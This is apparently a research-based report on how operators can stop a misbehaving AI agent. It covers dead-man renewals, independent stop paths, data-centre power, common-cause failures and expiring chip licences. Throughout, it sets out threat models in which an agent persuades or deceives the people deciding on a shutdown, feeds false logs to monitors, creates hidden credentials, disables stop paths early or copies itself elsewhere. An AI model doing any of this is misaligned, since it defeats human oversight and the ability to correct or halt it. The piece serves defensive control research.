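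These figures exclude the time needed to reach agreement. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) list four ways the measures taken before cutting a data centre's power could fail. One is that people cannot agree quickly enough that the system is out of control. They add that a capable system could cause such failures by persuading, deceiving or coercing the people who would otherwise order a shutdown.

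### Whether AI could talk the deciders out of it

The best evidence on persuasion is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either a person or an AI model without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A comparison group chatted with an AI model about something unrelated to politics.

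Across the first two experiments, the AI models moved opinion by 13.9 points more than the unrelated chat did. They also did better than every group of human persuaders. The humans had strong incentives, including prizes of up to £1,000 for most groups, and the debaters chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation.

| Human persuaders | AI's lead, in points on the 100-point scale |
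| --- | --- |
| Randomly chosen online workers | 8.2 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching against the AI | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |

In the fourth experiment, participants could donate some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the unrelated chat, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

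Hackenburg and colleagues trace the AI's lead to the amount of information it delivers. The debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about a minute and a half, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

Accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion, and participants were largely unable to tell when their partner was making things up. This is a problem for an engineer who asks the agent to explain an alarm, since she may receive dozens of plausible claims in a few seconds and have no time to check them.

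The participants in these experiments, however, were paid online volunteers, not trained staff deciding on a shutdown. They had no professional duty to be suspicious and little at stake. An engineer who follows a written rule, such as stopping the agent whenever two records of network traffic disagree, has less room to be persuaded than someone giving an opinion on a policy. The AI's lead over human persuaders was also smaller among participants who knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0. This is consistent with expertise offering some protection, but it doesn't show how well an engineer would resist. As in the sandbox tests, the models were following instructions, so the results measure only their ability to persuade.

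Other differences would favour the agent. Among the participants who returned after five to ten months, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, but an agent trying to avoid a shutdown may need to change the engineer's mind for only ten minutes. The AI in the experiments also talked to strangers, while the shop's agent may have worked with the engineer for months and have a record of which arguments she accepts.

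The voting rule determines how many people such an agent would have to persuade. Suppose it has a 30% chance of talking any one of the three deciders out of a needed stop, independently of the others. If all three have to agree to stop, the agent only has to persuade one and succeeds 66% of the time. If two have to agree, it has to persuade two and succeeds 22% of the time. If any one can order the stop, it has to persuade all three and succeeds less than 3% of the time. The last figure is probably too low for real colleagues, because an argument that convinces one engineer is likely to convince another with the same training.

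Limiting the agent to short, slow messages during an incident might reduce its influence, but in the experiments the restricted AI still changed people's opinions about as much as the coached debaters. Someone who decides from the cloud provider's record, without talking to the agent, is much less exposed to its arguments. The agent could still try to reach her through her colleagues, which is another reason to let her order a stop without waiting for them to agree.

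## Setting what happens when nobody responds

An engineer who is allowed to stop the agent on her own still can't do it while she is asleep. If incident tickets show that night alarms get a reply after forty minutes, an agent that has read them can predict forty minutes without interference. If the default is to keep running until somebody objects, the agent can use that time. A dead-man mechanism reverses the default by stopping the system unless it keeps receiving a signal to continue.

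### From train pedals to AI evaluations

A dead-man mechanism needs a signal, a time limit, an automatic stop if the limit passes without the signal, and a rule about who may send the signal. At the shop, the agent's passwords could expire every hour unless the engineer on duty renews them. Her renewal is the signal, and without it the agent loses the passwords whether or not it cooperates. Proposals for AI chips with expiring licences apply the same idea to hardware.

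On trains, the simplest version is a pedal that the driver holds down, and the brakes come on if he lets go. Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch describes a stricter version in *Loversall Carr Junction* (2023), in which an alarm sounds at set intervals and the driver has to release the pedal and press it again. These devices, called vigilance controls, typically wait, show a light, sound an alarm and finally apply the brakes, according to *Waterfall Railway Safety Investigation*, a crash report from the Ministry of Transport in New South Wales, Australia. The warnings give a driver who is merely slow to respond a chance to avoid a needless stop.

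A computer's watchdog timer is a counter that runs separately from the main program, which has to keep resetting it. If the program freezes, the counter runs out and the hardware usually restarts the computer. Restarting makes sense for a frozen web server, but an AI agent under suspicion should stay off. A watchdog timer is also reset by the software it monitors, whereas a dead-man mechanism for an AI agent requires that the agent be unable to send its own renewals.

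Since its July incident, OpenAI has been working on infrastructure that ends an evaluation if the staff it has paged don't respond within a short time. The countdown starts only after an alert, so a night without alerts doesn't stop the run needlessly. But if an agent cut off its operators without triggering an alert, the countdown would never start. Requiring operators to renew the run every hour would still end it in that case.

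What counts as a response also matters. In the OpenAI case that Rein links to, the run continued for hours after a person began reviewing the alert. If opening the alert were enough to cancel the countdown, the planned system would not have ended that run. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for pausing suspicious activity covers this gap, but only if staff follow it.

### Where the weak point moves

Suppose the shop's agent stops if nobody answers an alarm within ten minutes. If it predicts that the engineer won't respond for forty minutes, it can also predict that it will be off for the last thirty, so it gains nothing by waiting until she is asleep or by making her unreachable. This rule also satisfies Kerckhoffs's principle, because it still works if the agent knows the exact time limit.

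A system now needs the renewal signal to keep running, so the weak point moves to whatever produces that signal, such as the engineer's habits, the software that transmits her renewal, or an automatic process that sends one by mistake. An engineer who renews every hour without checking is worse than one who is asleep, because if she is asleep, the time runs out and the system stops.

The rule about who may renew needs care because a renewal lets the agent continue. If any one of three colleagues can renew, the agent has to persuade only one, just as it would if stopping it required all three to agree. Requiring two particular people to renew makes persuasion harder, but it nearly doubles the number of renewals that fail by accident. The shop could instead let one person renew, as long as a stop order from any colleague overrides the renewal.

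### The Waterfall accident

On 31 January 2003, a passenger train from Sydney to Port Kembla overturned on a curve about two kilometres south of Waterfall station. The driver and six of the 47 passengers died. The investigators found it highly probable that the driver had become incapacitated shortly after leaving the station. The train kept accelerating at full power and reached about 117 km/h on the curve, where a speed of about 110 km/h was enough to overturn it.

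The train had a dead-man pedal, which the driver had to hold in a central position. Too little or too much pressure would apply the emergency brakes. The pedal worked correctly when investigators tested it after the crash. But the driver weighed about 118 kg, and the weight of his legs had probably held the pedal in place. In simulator tests, people of more than 110 kg could hold it there without trying. On the trains that investigators measured, pressing the pedal into position took 84 to 96 newtons, but keeping it there took only about 39 to 54, roughly the weight of a 4 to 5.5 kg object.

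The pedal measured only force, but the railway treated that as proof that the driver was conscious. A renewal button for an AI agent has the same limitation, since it can detect a click but can't confirm that an attentive operator made it.

An instructor warned the railway in November 1988 that the weight of his legs would hold the pedal down. The manufacturer couldn't reproduce this, but in March 1991 it conceded that it was theoretically possible for a driver weighing more than 115 kg. Letters and studies about the system's faults accumulated for another twelve years, and the NSW Ministry of Transport found no evidence that anyone had improved its safety function. Routine inspections couldn't reveal the problem, because the only documented test was for an engineer to press the pedal until a light came on. That confirmed the pedal responded to a foot but didn't check whether the system would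 respond if a driver collapsed. For an AI agent, the equivalent of testing for a collapse is to withhold a renewal and see whether the agent stops.

Some drivers also defeated the pedal on purpose by wedging a signal flag against it. The investigators examined 29 randomly chosen cars and found matching wear marks in every one, although maintenance staff may have made some of them. Drivers had complained that the dead-man system was difficult to use and caused injuries similar to repetitive strain injury. People have a reason to get around a mechanism that makes their work harder. Staff at a software company could do so by writing a script that renews the passwords automatically every hour.

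The guard at the other end of the train was supposed to be a second safeguard, but nobody had trained him to recognise a runaway train. He realised something was wrong only when the train failed to brake at the usual place, and by then it was too late.

A study commissioned by the crash inquiry concluded that a vigilance control would have prevented the accident. The driver probably made his last control movement about 68 seconds before the train passed the signal near the crash site, which would have left enough time for the control to give its warnings and apply the brakes. But a time limit can't prevent harm that happens before it expires, and the investigators cautioned that on other stretches of track, a train could overturn before even the shortest vigilance cycle had finished.

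### Renewing by habit

Making the driver respond at intervals solves the problem of the heavy leg, but people can respond without paying attention. In 2022, a train driver approached Loversall Carr Junction in England after about 78 minutes of only green signals. The driver then had to acknowledge four warnings from a separate system, and did so within 0.3 to 1.2 seconds each time while still operating the pedal. These responses didn't restore the driver's awareness, and a collision followed. *Loversall Carr Junction* cites earlier investigations and research showing that drivers can answer such warnings automatically, even when fatigued.

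The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) had described a more extreme version in its *Safety Recommendation* (1991), after a train collision in Georgia that killed three people. The NTSB thought that the driver might have reset his vigilance device without fully waking up, since a sleeping person can perceive a familiar light and respond with a familiar movement. Drivers had often tampered with earlier devices because those interfered with their work, and the improved device was so easy to reset that it no longer required conscious thought. The NTSB asked the industry to study a device that required a cognitive response. The federal railroad regulator later declined to spend more on the idea, pointing to its work on systems that keep trains apart automatically. In 1997 the NTSB still wanted a device that nobody could reset by reflex.

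Activity that seems to come from an operator sometimes doesn't involve a person at all. NTSB's *Collision of Two Union Pacific Railroad Freight Trains* describes a 2014 accident at Hoxie, Arkansas, that killed both crew members of one train, who had fallen asleep. The locomotive had an alertness device that monitored the driver's activity, but its automatic horn sequencer prevented the device from working whenever the sequencer was active. An AI company could make the same mistake by counting any activity in an engineer's account as a sign that she is supervising the agent, when much of that activity comes from scheduled programs.

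For the shop, a cognitive response might mean that the engineer has to read the last hour's outgoing traffic from the cloud provider's record and enter the total. She then couldn't renew without looking at the evidence, unless the agent fetched the number for her. But if each check takes three minutes, hourly renewal takes 72 minutes a day, which gives her a strong reason to automate it. Less frequent renewals would make careful checks more realistic, but they would require a longer time limit.

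### How often to renew

Suppose people accidentally miss 0.1% of renewals, for example because of a dead phone battery. The table shows the effect at different renewal intervals. The last column assumes that the agent can take at most 500 customer records an hour.

| Renewal interval | False stops | Longest run after operators lose contact | Most records taken in that time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
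| 5 minutes | 105 a year | 5 minutes | about 42 |
| 1 hour | 9 a year | 1 hour | 500 |
| 1 day | 1 every three years | 1 day | 12,000 |
| 1 week | 1 every 19 years | 1 week | 84,000 |

Halving the interval halves the longest run but doubles the number of false stops, so changing the interval alone can't improve both. Adding a second chance to respond can prevent most false stops while making the longest run only slightly longer, which is why vigilance controls give warnings before they brake. Suppose a missed hourly renewal triggers a call to a colleague, who has ten minutes to respond and fails to do so 5% of the time. The shop then has about one false stop every two years, almost as few as with daily renewal, while the longest run rises only from 60 to 70 minutes. This assumes that the two people fail independently. The second chance doesn't help if a network outage cuts off both of them.

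The best interval depends on what each kind of error costs. Let C be the cost of a false stop, h the cost of an hour of harm, and n the number of times a year that the operators lose contact with an agent that is doing harm. If they lose contact at a random moment, the agent runs for half the interval on average. With an interval of T hours, the expected cost per year is

8.76 × C/T + n × h × T/2

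This is lowest when the two terms are equal. If an hour of harm is ten times as bad as a false stop, and such a loss of contact happens once every ten years, the best interval is about 4.2 hours. But an agent that knows when the last renewal took place can act immediately afterwards and use the whole interval. The second term then doubles, and the best interval falls to about 3 hours. An agent's ability to predict its operators therefore justifies a moderately shorter limit.

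### Two nuclear designs with opposite defaults

Designers of nuclear weapons have also had to decide what should happen if no order arrives. A permissive action link is a lock that keeps a weapon unusable until someone enters the right code. If everyone who has the code is dead or unreachable, the weapon stays locked. Some later models disable the weapon after too many wrong codes, and it then stays disabled until it is reassembled at a weapons plant.

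The United States developed these locks in the early 1960s, partly to keep control of weapons stationed with allies. Their general purpose is public, but most technical details are secret. For a long time the US Navy did not use them on its submarines, partly because communication with a submarine is unreliable. Staying locked by default is a serious drawback where silence is normal, because the weapon can't be used until a message gets through.

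The best-known dispute is about a related lock on Minuteman missiles. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, said that until 1977 the code was eight zeros. The Pentagon told Congress that such a code had never been used to enable a Minuteman, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014). Blair (2015) replied by citing a 1973 technical manual, under which the switches would normally be set to 00000000. The launch checklist contained no step for entering any other code.

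Blair also quoted a 1977 official history by the Strategic Air Command, which operated the missiles. It describes a plan to remove the enabling code from the launch centres so that nobody could launch without authorisation while one crew member slept. If Blair's quotation is accurate, the code had previously been kept inside the launch centres, which supports his main point regardless of which digits the crews used. A lock can't enforce outside permission if its code is stored next to it. The same would be true of an AI system with access to the key that renews its own passwords. Today the codes for enabling and launching Minuteman III missiles come from the National Security Agency and US Strategic Command, according to F.E. Warren Air Force Base's *The myth of the big red button*.

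The Soviet Union built Perimeter for the opposite situation, in which an American attack had killed the commanders before they could order retaliation. *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (Ryabikhin, 2019) cites the Russian defence ministry as saying that Perimeter was introduced in 1986, but KPBS (2009) gives 1984, so the date is uncertain. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces confirmed that the system existed and was still on duty. Russia has not officially disclosed its capabilities.

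Sources disagree mainly about how much Perimeter does by itself. RAND describes it as an automated system that allows a launch without oversight or real-time commands from national leaders. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation summarises reporting by the journalist Nicholas Thompson, in which the system passes the authority to launch to one man in a hidden bunker. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* gives the account of Yarynich, who helped build it. By his account, officials first had to switch the system on in a crisis. It then looked for signs of a nuclear explosion with seismic, radiation and air pressure sensors, and if it found any, tried to contact the leaders. It moved towards retaliation only if it could not reach them, and even then it was not fully automatic. Yarynich's account is the most detailed, but the system is secret and there is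 no public documentation to check it against.

On any of these accounts, losing contact with the leadership brings a launch closer, while a permissive action link keeps the weapon locked. AI operators should want their systems to work like the link, because an agent should not gain freedom by losing contact with its operators. They can still use part of the reasoning behind Perimeter, which is that an attacker gains much less by killing the commanders if retaliation will follow anyway. Likewise, an agent gains nothing by cutting off its operators if silence ends its run.

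Ordinary software often has a default closer to Perimeter's. Many cloud services automatically restart a program that stops, because they treat the stop as a fault. The shop's engineer would have to turn this feature off for the agent, or the servers might restart it minutes after its time ran out.

RAND treats a false warning of attack from Perimeter, Russia's nuclear retaliation system, as one of three main ways a nuclear war could start by accident. A mistaken stop of an AI agent, by contrast, is usually easy to reverse, so in most cases it is safe to stop the agent when nobody responds.

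### Services that cannot safely stop

A train can brake by default because a stationary train is usually safe. Stopping is not a safe default for an aircraft in flight or for a hospital whose AI system dispatches ambulances. In such cases, a missed renewal should trigger a fallback mode, a reduced form of the service that runs without the AI system or gives it much less access.

The safest fallback leaves out the AI system. The hospital could return to human dispatchers with telephones and a map, or use a simple program that sends the nearest free ambulance. Such a program would make worse choices than the AI system, but it couldn't predict or persuade anyone. The switch to the fallback must not depend on the AI system either, or the system under suspicion would control its own replacement.

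If no replacement is good enough, the AI system has to keep running with fewer permissions. The shop's agent could keep the website online but lose its access to customer records and outside networks. The agent can then benefit again when nobody responds, though only through what it is still allowed to do. This also removes the time limit, because the restricted agent could run for as long as nobody responds. Operators can restore a limit by adding stages, such as restricting the agent an hour after a missed renewal and handing its remaining work to people after four hours.

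*Principles for new ASI Safety Paradigms* (2021) proposes a far more ambitious version for a hypothetical artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI system far more capable than people. Computers and other devices would enter a safe mode if a regular "All-OK" signal stopped arriving. This mode would protect a device from being taken over again, and its users would supposedly notice no difference. If so, false stops would do almost no harm. But a fault in the signal could put a huge number of devices into safe mode at once, a common-cause failure, so the switch would have to go unnoticed in hospitals and power stations as well as on telephones.

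A fallback also gets worse when nobody uses it. If the hospital's staff haven't dispatched an ambulance by hand for three years, the engineer on duty knows that letting the time run out would be dangerous. She will renew even if the evidence against the AI system is strong, and a system that can predict her will predict this. The hospital could have its dispatchers work without the AI system for a few quiet hours every month. They would keep their skills, and the hospital would find out, before an emergency, how much longer patients wait when staff dispatch ambulances by hand.

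## Building ways to stop that do not depend on one another

When a time limit runs out, something still has to cut the agent off. The shop's agent loses its passwords, but that stops it only if it has no others. Operators therefore need several routes by which a stop order can take effect (stop paths), and these should fail for different reasons. If one stolen login can defeat them all, several paths are little better than one.

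### The stop paths, from narrow to broad

Most of the table below comes from a ladder of six responses that Colgan and colleagues drew up at Brown University. The lowest rung, detection, stops nothing by itself, so the table starts with the narrowest stop, which is ending a single session.

| Stop path | Who controls it | What else it disrupts | What defeats it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Session | The company using the agent | Almost nothing | Work the agent has already started elsewhere |
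| Credentials | The company, and the services that accept them | Other programs with the same credentials | Accounts that nobody knows about |
| Model | Whoever runs the model | Everyone who uses that copy of the model | Copies on other people's machines |
| Network | The cloud provider, then internet carriers and exchanges | Everything behind the blocked connection | A single missed route |
| Facility | The data centre's operator | Every customer in the building | An operator who is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
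| Grid power | The utility, the grid operator or the government | The whole site, and possibly the local grid | Backup power, or computers in another country |

Companies already sell tools for narrow shutdowns. Axios describes Agent Kill Switch, a product from MuleSoft, which is part of the software company Salesforce. An operator can use it to halt one request, one session, one agent or, in an emergency, a whole company account. The product then blocks the credentials the agent needs. The vendor says the order holds even if the agent tries to evade it, but this is a claim about its own product.

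Operators can revoke only the credentials they have on record. The shop can cancel every password it gave the agent, but not an account that the agent opened with another firm. Colgan and colleagues say that AI agents have already acquired and used credentials, tokens and accounts unknown to their operators.

Who can stop the model depends on who runs it. The shop downloaded its model's weights, so the developer has no control over that copy and the shop has to stop it. If the shop used a model over the internet instead, the developer could refuse to serve the model.

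Disconnecting a system from the network appears twice on the Brown ladder. Voluntary disconnection by a developer or cloud provider is quick and sits near the bottom. If they refuse, someone has to compel the internet carriers, the exchanges where networks meet, and the firm that rents out space for the servers to cut the connections. This step sits near the top because it involves many private companies, and one missed connection may be enough for the system to keep running.

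A higher step on the ladder can be less disruptive than a lower one. In the CSET guide to kill switches, Feldgoise and colleagues point out that each level of the technology has both precise and blunt stops. A network stop, for example, can block one address or cut the connections between many. Unplugging only the shop's rented servers would disturb far fewer people than withdrawing a model that millions use.

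They also argue that the right way to stop a system depends on the incident. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, the provider can block his address or restrict his access. If an agent has escaped from a closed environment without its operators noticing, stopping it may require combining broader measures, with more coordination.

Each way of stopping an agent also requires the operators to know different things. To stop it by revoking its credentials, they need a complete list of those credentials. To stop it by shutting down a building, they only need to know that it runs there and nowhere else, but they also need the cooperation of people who don't work for them.

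### Why cutting the power may not stop a data centre

Most people first think of stopping a computer by unplugging it, which works for a single server. Vermeer of RAND told Hall that at a local level "you literally unplug a cable." Shutting down a whole data centre by cutting its power from outside is much harder, because its owners have built it to keep running when the grid fails.

Colgan and colleagues report that on-site backup power kept data centres running in two recent events when their connection to the grid was severed. NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, describes one such case, in Virginia on 10 July 2024, in its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. A failed part on a transmission line caused six voltage drops within 82 seconds, each lasting at most 66 milliseconds. Data centres using about 1,500 megawatts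 were switched to backup systems by their own protective equipment, although the utility had not disconnected any of them.

A data centre's batteries take over instantly when the voltage drops. They can carry the load only briefly, but in a full outage they last until a generator starts. Some data centres also count disturbances and, typically after three within a minute, switch to backup power until someone reconnects them by hand. This explains most of the 2024 event, in which about 1,260 megawatts of load left the grid at the third drop and didn't return for hours.

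A larger case followed on 22 July 2026. According to the regional grid operator PJM, data centres using about 3,800 megawatts, nearly 4% of its customers' total demand at the time, left the grid without warning after a line failed in Northern Virginia. When the first group disconnected, the voltage rose, which drove a second group of 1,099 megawatts onto backup power also. PJM brought supply and demand back within its limits in nine minutes. A government that wanted to cut off several large sites at once would have to prepare for the same disturbance, and backup power might keep the computers running.

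In these events the data centres disconnected themselves from the grid, so the cases don't show what would happen if a utility cut one off and kept it cut off. But the batteries and generators would respond to the loss of power in the same way, and the site could run until its fuel ran out. Stopping it sooner would require the data centre's staff to turn off the generators. A government would cut the grid connection only after the data centre's operator had failed to act, so this last resort partly depends on the same people whose refusal or absence made it necessary.

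Some sites hardly depend on the grid. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) cites the risk analysis firm Occam Edge, which counted 12 projects, with an announced capacity of about 10.6 gigawatts, that would get most of their power on site. One off-grid data centre in Virginia lost its gas turbines for 24 hours in July 2026 and ran on diesel generators instead.

Cutting the power may also take too long. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug* (2026) notes that the authorities might eventually get a court order, but that by then the agent could have copied itself elsewhere.

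### How one system could defeat several paths

The Brown researchers base their case on an imagined agent that is moderately capable rather than superintelligent. A mid-sized firm has adapted it from a licensed model for commercial hacking work and runs it on rented space in a known data centre. Over several weeks, the agent gains unauthorised access to a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals, and starts extracting payments from them.

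In this scenario, the firm's own monitoring shows nothing wrong because the agent supplies it with false logs. Revoking credentials fails because the agent has created more of them, and nobody has a full list. The model's developer can't help either, since the licence gives it no control over the adapted agent or the machines it runs on. The remaining options for stopping the agent are the data centre's operator, the network companies and the grid.

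If the best records of the agent's behaviour come from the agent, the false logs also weaken every later way of stopping it, including those with no technical connection to the logs. A data centre's operator will want evidence before it cuts off a paying customer, and a judge will want evidence before ordering it to do so.

Colgan and colleagues describe four ways in which people may reach the last rung: (1) the developer is unwilling to act, (2) the developer is unable to act, (3) the system has turned the developer's own credentials and monitoring against it, or (4) people fail to agree in time that control has been lost. All four are extraordinarily unlikely to happen together by accident, but a capable system could help bring about each of them by influencing people or by compromising the computers that would carry the stop order. Colgan and colleagues conclude that all four at once is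 "the situation an adversarial system would try to arrange."

An AI system that can predict its operators can more easily defeat several shutdown methods. If it has read a shop's emergency plan, for example, it can prepare for each step in the order an engineer will take it. A power failure, by contrast, doesn't depend on what she will try next.

The scenario is invented, and no public incident has followed it in full. It also assumes that the agent stays where it is. Colgan and colleagues concede that if an agent can set itself up elsewhere faster than people can detect it and issue an order, shutting it down is unlikely to work. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so a copy could run in more places than could have trained it, including smaller ones that are harder to detect.

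A copy of the agent on a machine in another country defeats the facility stop, the power cut and the local network block, because all three work only at one location. Revoking the shop's passwords still locks that copy out of the shop's systems, wherever it is running. An account that nobody knows about still works after the passwords are revoked, but an agent that exists only on the shop's servers can't use it once the servers are off. The shop therefore gains more from combining one stop that acts on access with one that acts on the machines than from two of either kind.

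### Keeping the stop separate from what it stops

Chemical plants and refineries have had to solve a similar problem. Feldgoise and colleagues identify the plants' shutdown equipment, called safety instrumented systems, as an established counterpart to the AI kill switch. A plant's ordinary control system keeps temperatures and pressures where they should be. The safety system acts only when a measurement passes a dangerous limit, and then it shuts the process down.

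IEC 61511, the international standard for these systems in the process industries, requires the control system to be separate and independent enough that it can't compromise the safety system. Otherwise, a single fault could both create a danger and disable the protection against it. For example, if a tank's pressure sensor sticks at a normal reading, the control system will keep heating the tank, and a safety system that reads the same sensor won't intervene. A safety system with its own sensor, computer and valve can still shut the tank down.

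The standard allows an exception for a control system that itself meets the requirements for safety equipment. The exception is of little use for AI, because nobody can yet certify a model to anything like that level.

At the shop, the agent's log corresponds to the shared sensor, and the software that runs the agent corresponds to the shared computer if that software must also carry out the stop order. Yue's runaway email agent was an extreme case, because her stop orders went to the agent itself.

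Shutdown methods can share a dependency that is easy to miss. Suppose the engineer can end the agent's session, revoke its passwords or disconnect its servers, but she does all three through the same company login. If the agent takes over that account, or merely locks her out of it, she loses all three methods. If she can also phone the cloud provider and identify herself in some other way, she has a way to stop the agent that doesn't depend on the login. The call could still fail for other reasons, such as nobody at the provider answering at three in the morning.

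### The Triton attack

For most of the field's history, safety engineers had to protect their systems against faults and mistakes. In 2017, intruders attacked a safety system at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia with Triton, the first publicly known malware built to attack this kind of system.

The intruders reached the plant's safety controllers over its computer networks, so the separation was incomplete in practice. They then tried to reprogram the controllers. In August some of the controllers detected an inconsistency and shut the process down, and the investigation uncovered the malware. FireEye, the security company that responded, judged with moderate confidence that the intruders had caused the shutdown by accident while developing the ability to do physical damage.

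An industrial plant keeps running as before when its safety shutdown system is disabled, so the loss becomes apparent only when something else goes wrong. An attacker who wants to cause an explosion therefore has a reason to disable the shutdown system first, well before doing anything that would trigger that system. An AI agent that expects its operators to stop it would have the same reason to disable their ways of stopping it early. The operators may discover that a stop path no longer works only when they try to use it.

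Redundancy helped in a way its designers probably hadn't planned. Each controller has three processors that check one another, mainly to catch hardware faults, and the shutdown followed when the code on them failed a comparison. More careful intruders might have avoided the mismatch, and three identical processors running the same altered program would then have passed the comparison. The shutdown also depended on the controllers' default, which was to stop the plant when they detected a problem with themselves, much as a dead-man mechanism stops a train when it gets no signal from the driver.

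People who worked on the response later said that the plant had also shut down in June, and that staff and the manufacturer had blamed a mechanical fault. The intruders stayed in the network for two more months. An unexplained false stop can be the only visible sign that someone is interfering with the safety system.

People carried out this attack, and in 2022 US prosecutors charged an employee of a Russian government research institute over it. The attack is evidence of what a patient, intelligent opponent would target, but not of how likely an AI system is to try the same.

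### Counting the failures that paths share

A login that every stop path needs is a source of common-cause failure. Safety engineers often estimate the effect of such failures with the beta-factor model, in which β is the share of each path's failures that hit the other paths too. If each of two paths fails with probability p, the chance that both fail is

P = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The term βp is the chance of a shared failure. The squared term is the chance that both paths fail independently at the same time.

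Suppose each path fails 1 time in 100. If the paths are fully independent (β = 0), they fail together 1 time in 10,000. If 10% of failures are shared (β = 0.1), shared failures contribute 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 and separate failures contribute 0.009² = 0.000081. The total is 0.001081, or about 1 in 925. That is almost eleven times the rate for independent paths, and nearly all of it comes from shared failures.

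| Share of failures that hit every path | Two paths all fail | Three paths all fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 5,050 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 10% | 1 in 925 | 1 in 999 |
| 50% | 1 in 199 | 1 in 200 |

When 10% of failures are shared, a third path for stopping the agent barely helps. Reducing the shared failures from 10% to 1% makes two paths more than five times as reliable. So the shop should find out what its existing paths have in common before it adds another.

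Adding a path also has drawbacks. If each path stops the agent by mistake once a year, two paths cause two false stops a year. Someone else could also take over the new path and use it to switch off the shop.

For industrial equipment, engineers estimate β, the share of failures that affect redundant parts together, from failure records or from checklists that ask whether the parts share a design, a location or a maintenance crew. Typical values for sensors and valves are between 1% and 10%. No such records exist for stopping AI agents. Even if they did, accident records would underestimate β for an opponent that deliberately looks for the shared part. If a capable agent has a 5% chance of taking over a login that both paths need, the paths will fail together at least 5% of the time, however reliable the equipment has been so far.

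The model is therefore more useful for comparing designs than for predicting how often a stop will fail. It also doesn't identify what the paths share, which may lie outside the company. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that failures may become correlated if essential institutions depend on the same models, infrastructure or decision processes. Two seemingly independent cloud providers may use the same login service, or have the same AI model reading their alarms. If one false report persuades everyone that no stop is needed, nobody will use any of the paths.

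### Whether a kill switch can contain an incident

Some critics think the focus on stopping AI systems is misplaced. Smith (2026), in *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*, an opinion piece for TechRadar, declares the kill switch dead and favours containment. After the Hugging Face incident, ABI Research's *License to Kill* made the related criticism that existing methods for managing powerful accounts concentrate on revoking access and don't also contain the agent. On this view, defences that rely only on revoking access have already failed.

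The criticism is right about harm done before the stop, and about agents that can move faster than people can decide.

Several experts interviewed by Hall share the doubts about a single switch but still think it is useful to be able to stop a system. Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School prefers to talk about "an ecosystem of actions" that stop, isolate or safely degrade a system, and says it depends on companies deciding in advance how they will respond. Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute considers the switch metaphor reductive because so many technologies are involved. Vermeer says stopping a system everywhere in the world would be "an almost impossible thing to do", but he believes local measures could be enough for the incidents seen so far. He also believes existing security tools could isolate a system as long as defenders know where it is running.

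Much of the disagreement arises because people have different incidents in mind. Vermeer's local cut-off is for a system on known machines, while the strongest objections concern one that has already spread beyond them. Most companies' systems are still on known machines today, and the companies will want to use containment to keep them there.

Containment and stopping also make each other more effective. With the limit of 500 customer records an hour, an agent that the engineer stops after forty minutes has taken at most about 333. Without the limit, it might have taken the entire database in that time, and without the stop, it would have kept taking records. Containment can fail, as it did in AISI's hacking exercise in July, so someone still has to be able to end the run.

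If an agent has spread to machines that nobody can locate, no path in the table is reliable. For this worst case, Vermeer has explored "hunter/killer" AI agents that would track down and disrupt a rogue system, an idea that Hall calls far more speculative. Operators who released such an agent would have a second capable AI system on other people's machines, and would need a way to stop it too.

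## Stopping at the chip

Most ways of stopping an AI system require someone to find the right machine and get an order to it. A system that has copied itself to an unknown data centre still has to run on chips. If those chips can compute only with a permit that expires, whoever issues the permits can stop the chips by not renewing them, without knowing where the chips are.

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that the only reliable kind of remote off-switch is a permit the chip needs to keep running. The owner of a chip controls what information reaches it, so he could block an order to stop. Blocking a permit only makes the chip stop sooner, so the permit is a dead-man mechanism built into hardware.

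### How an expiring licence works

The permit is a small, digitally signed file called a licence. The issuer computes the signature from the file and a secret number called the private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the issuer signed the file and that nobody has changed it since, but can't use that key to sign a new licence.

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a simple version of chip licensing. The chip's owner sends the chip's identity number to a regulator, who, if they approve, signs a licence for that chip alone. The sample licence allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles, the ticks by which a chip times its work. At 1.5 billion cycles a second, the licence lasts just under eight days.

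When the chip starts up, a protected part of it checks the licence's signature and confirms that the licence is for this chip and that the chip hasn't used it before. The chip then records the licence as used and begins to work. Each clock cycle reduces the licence's allowance, and at zero the chip stops and checks for another licence. If it has none, it stays stopped until one arrives. In a milder version, which *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) mentions, the chip keeps running at reduced capacity.

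Switching the chip off cancels the rest of its current licence, so nobody can get an expired chip working again by restarting it. This fits ISO's rule that resetting an emergency stop must not start the machine.

### What exists and what is still a design

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, brought the idea to a wider policy audience. It proposes a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre chip. The module would block the chip if its licence or software were out of date. CNAS says much of the necessary technology is already in use. An iPhone, for example, will not install unauthorised applications, and Google remotely checks that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres.

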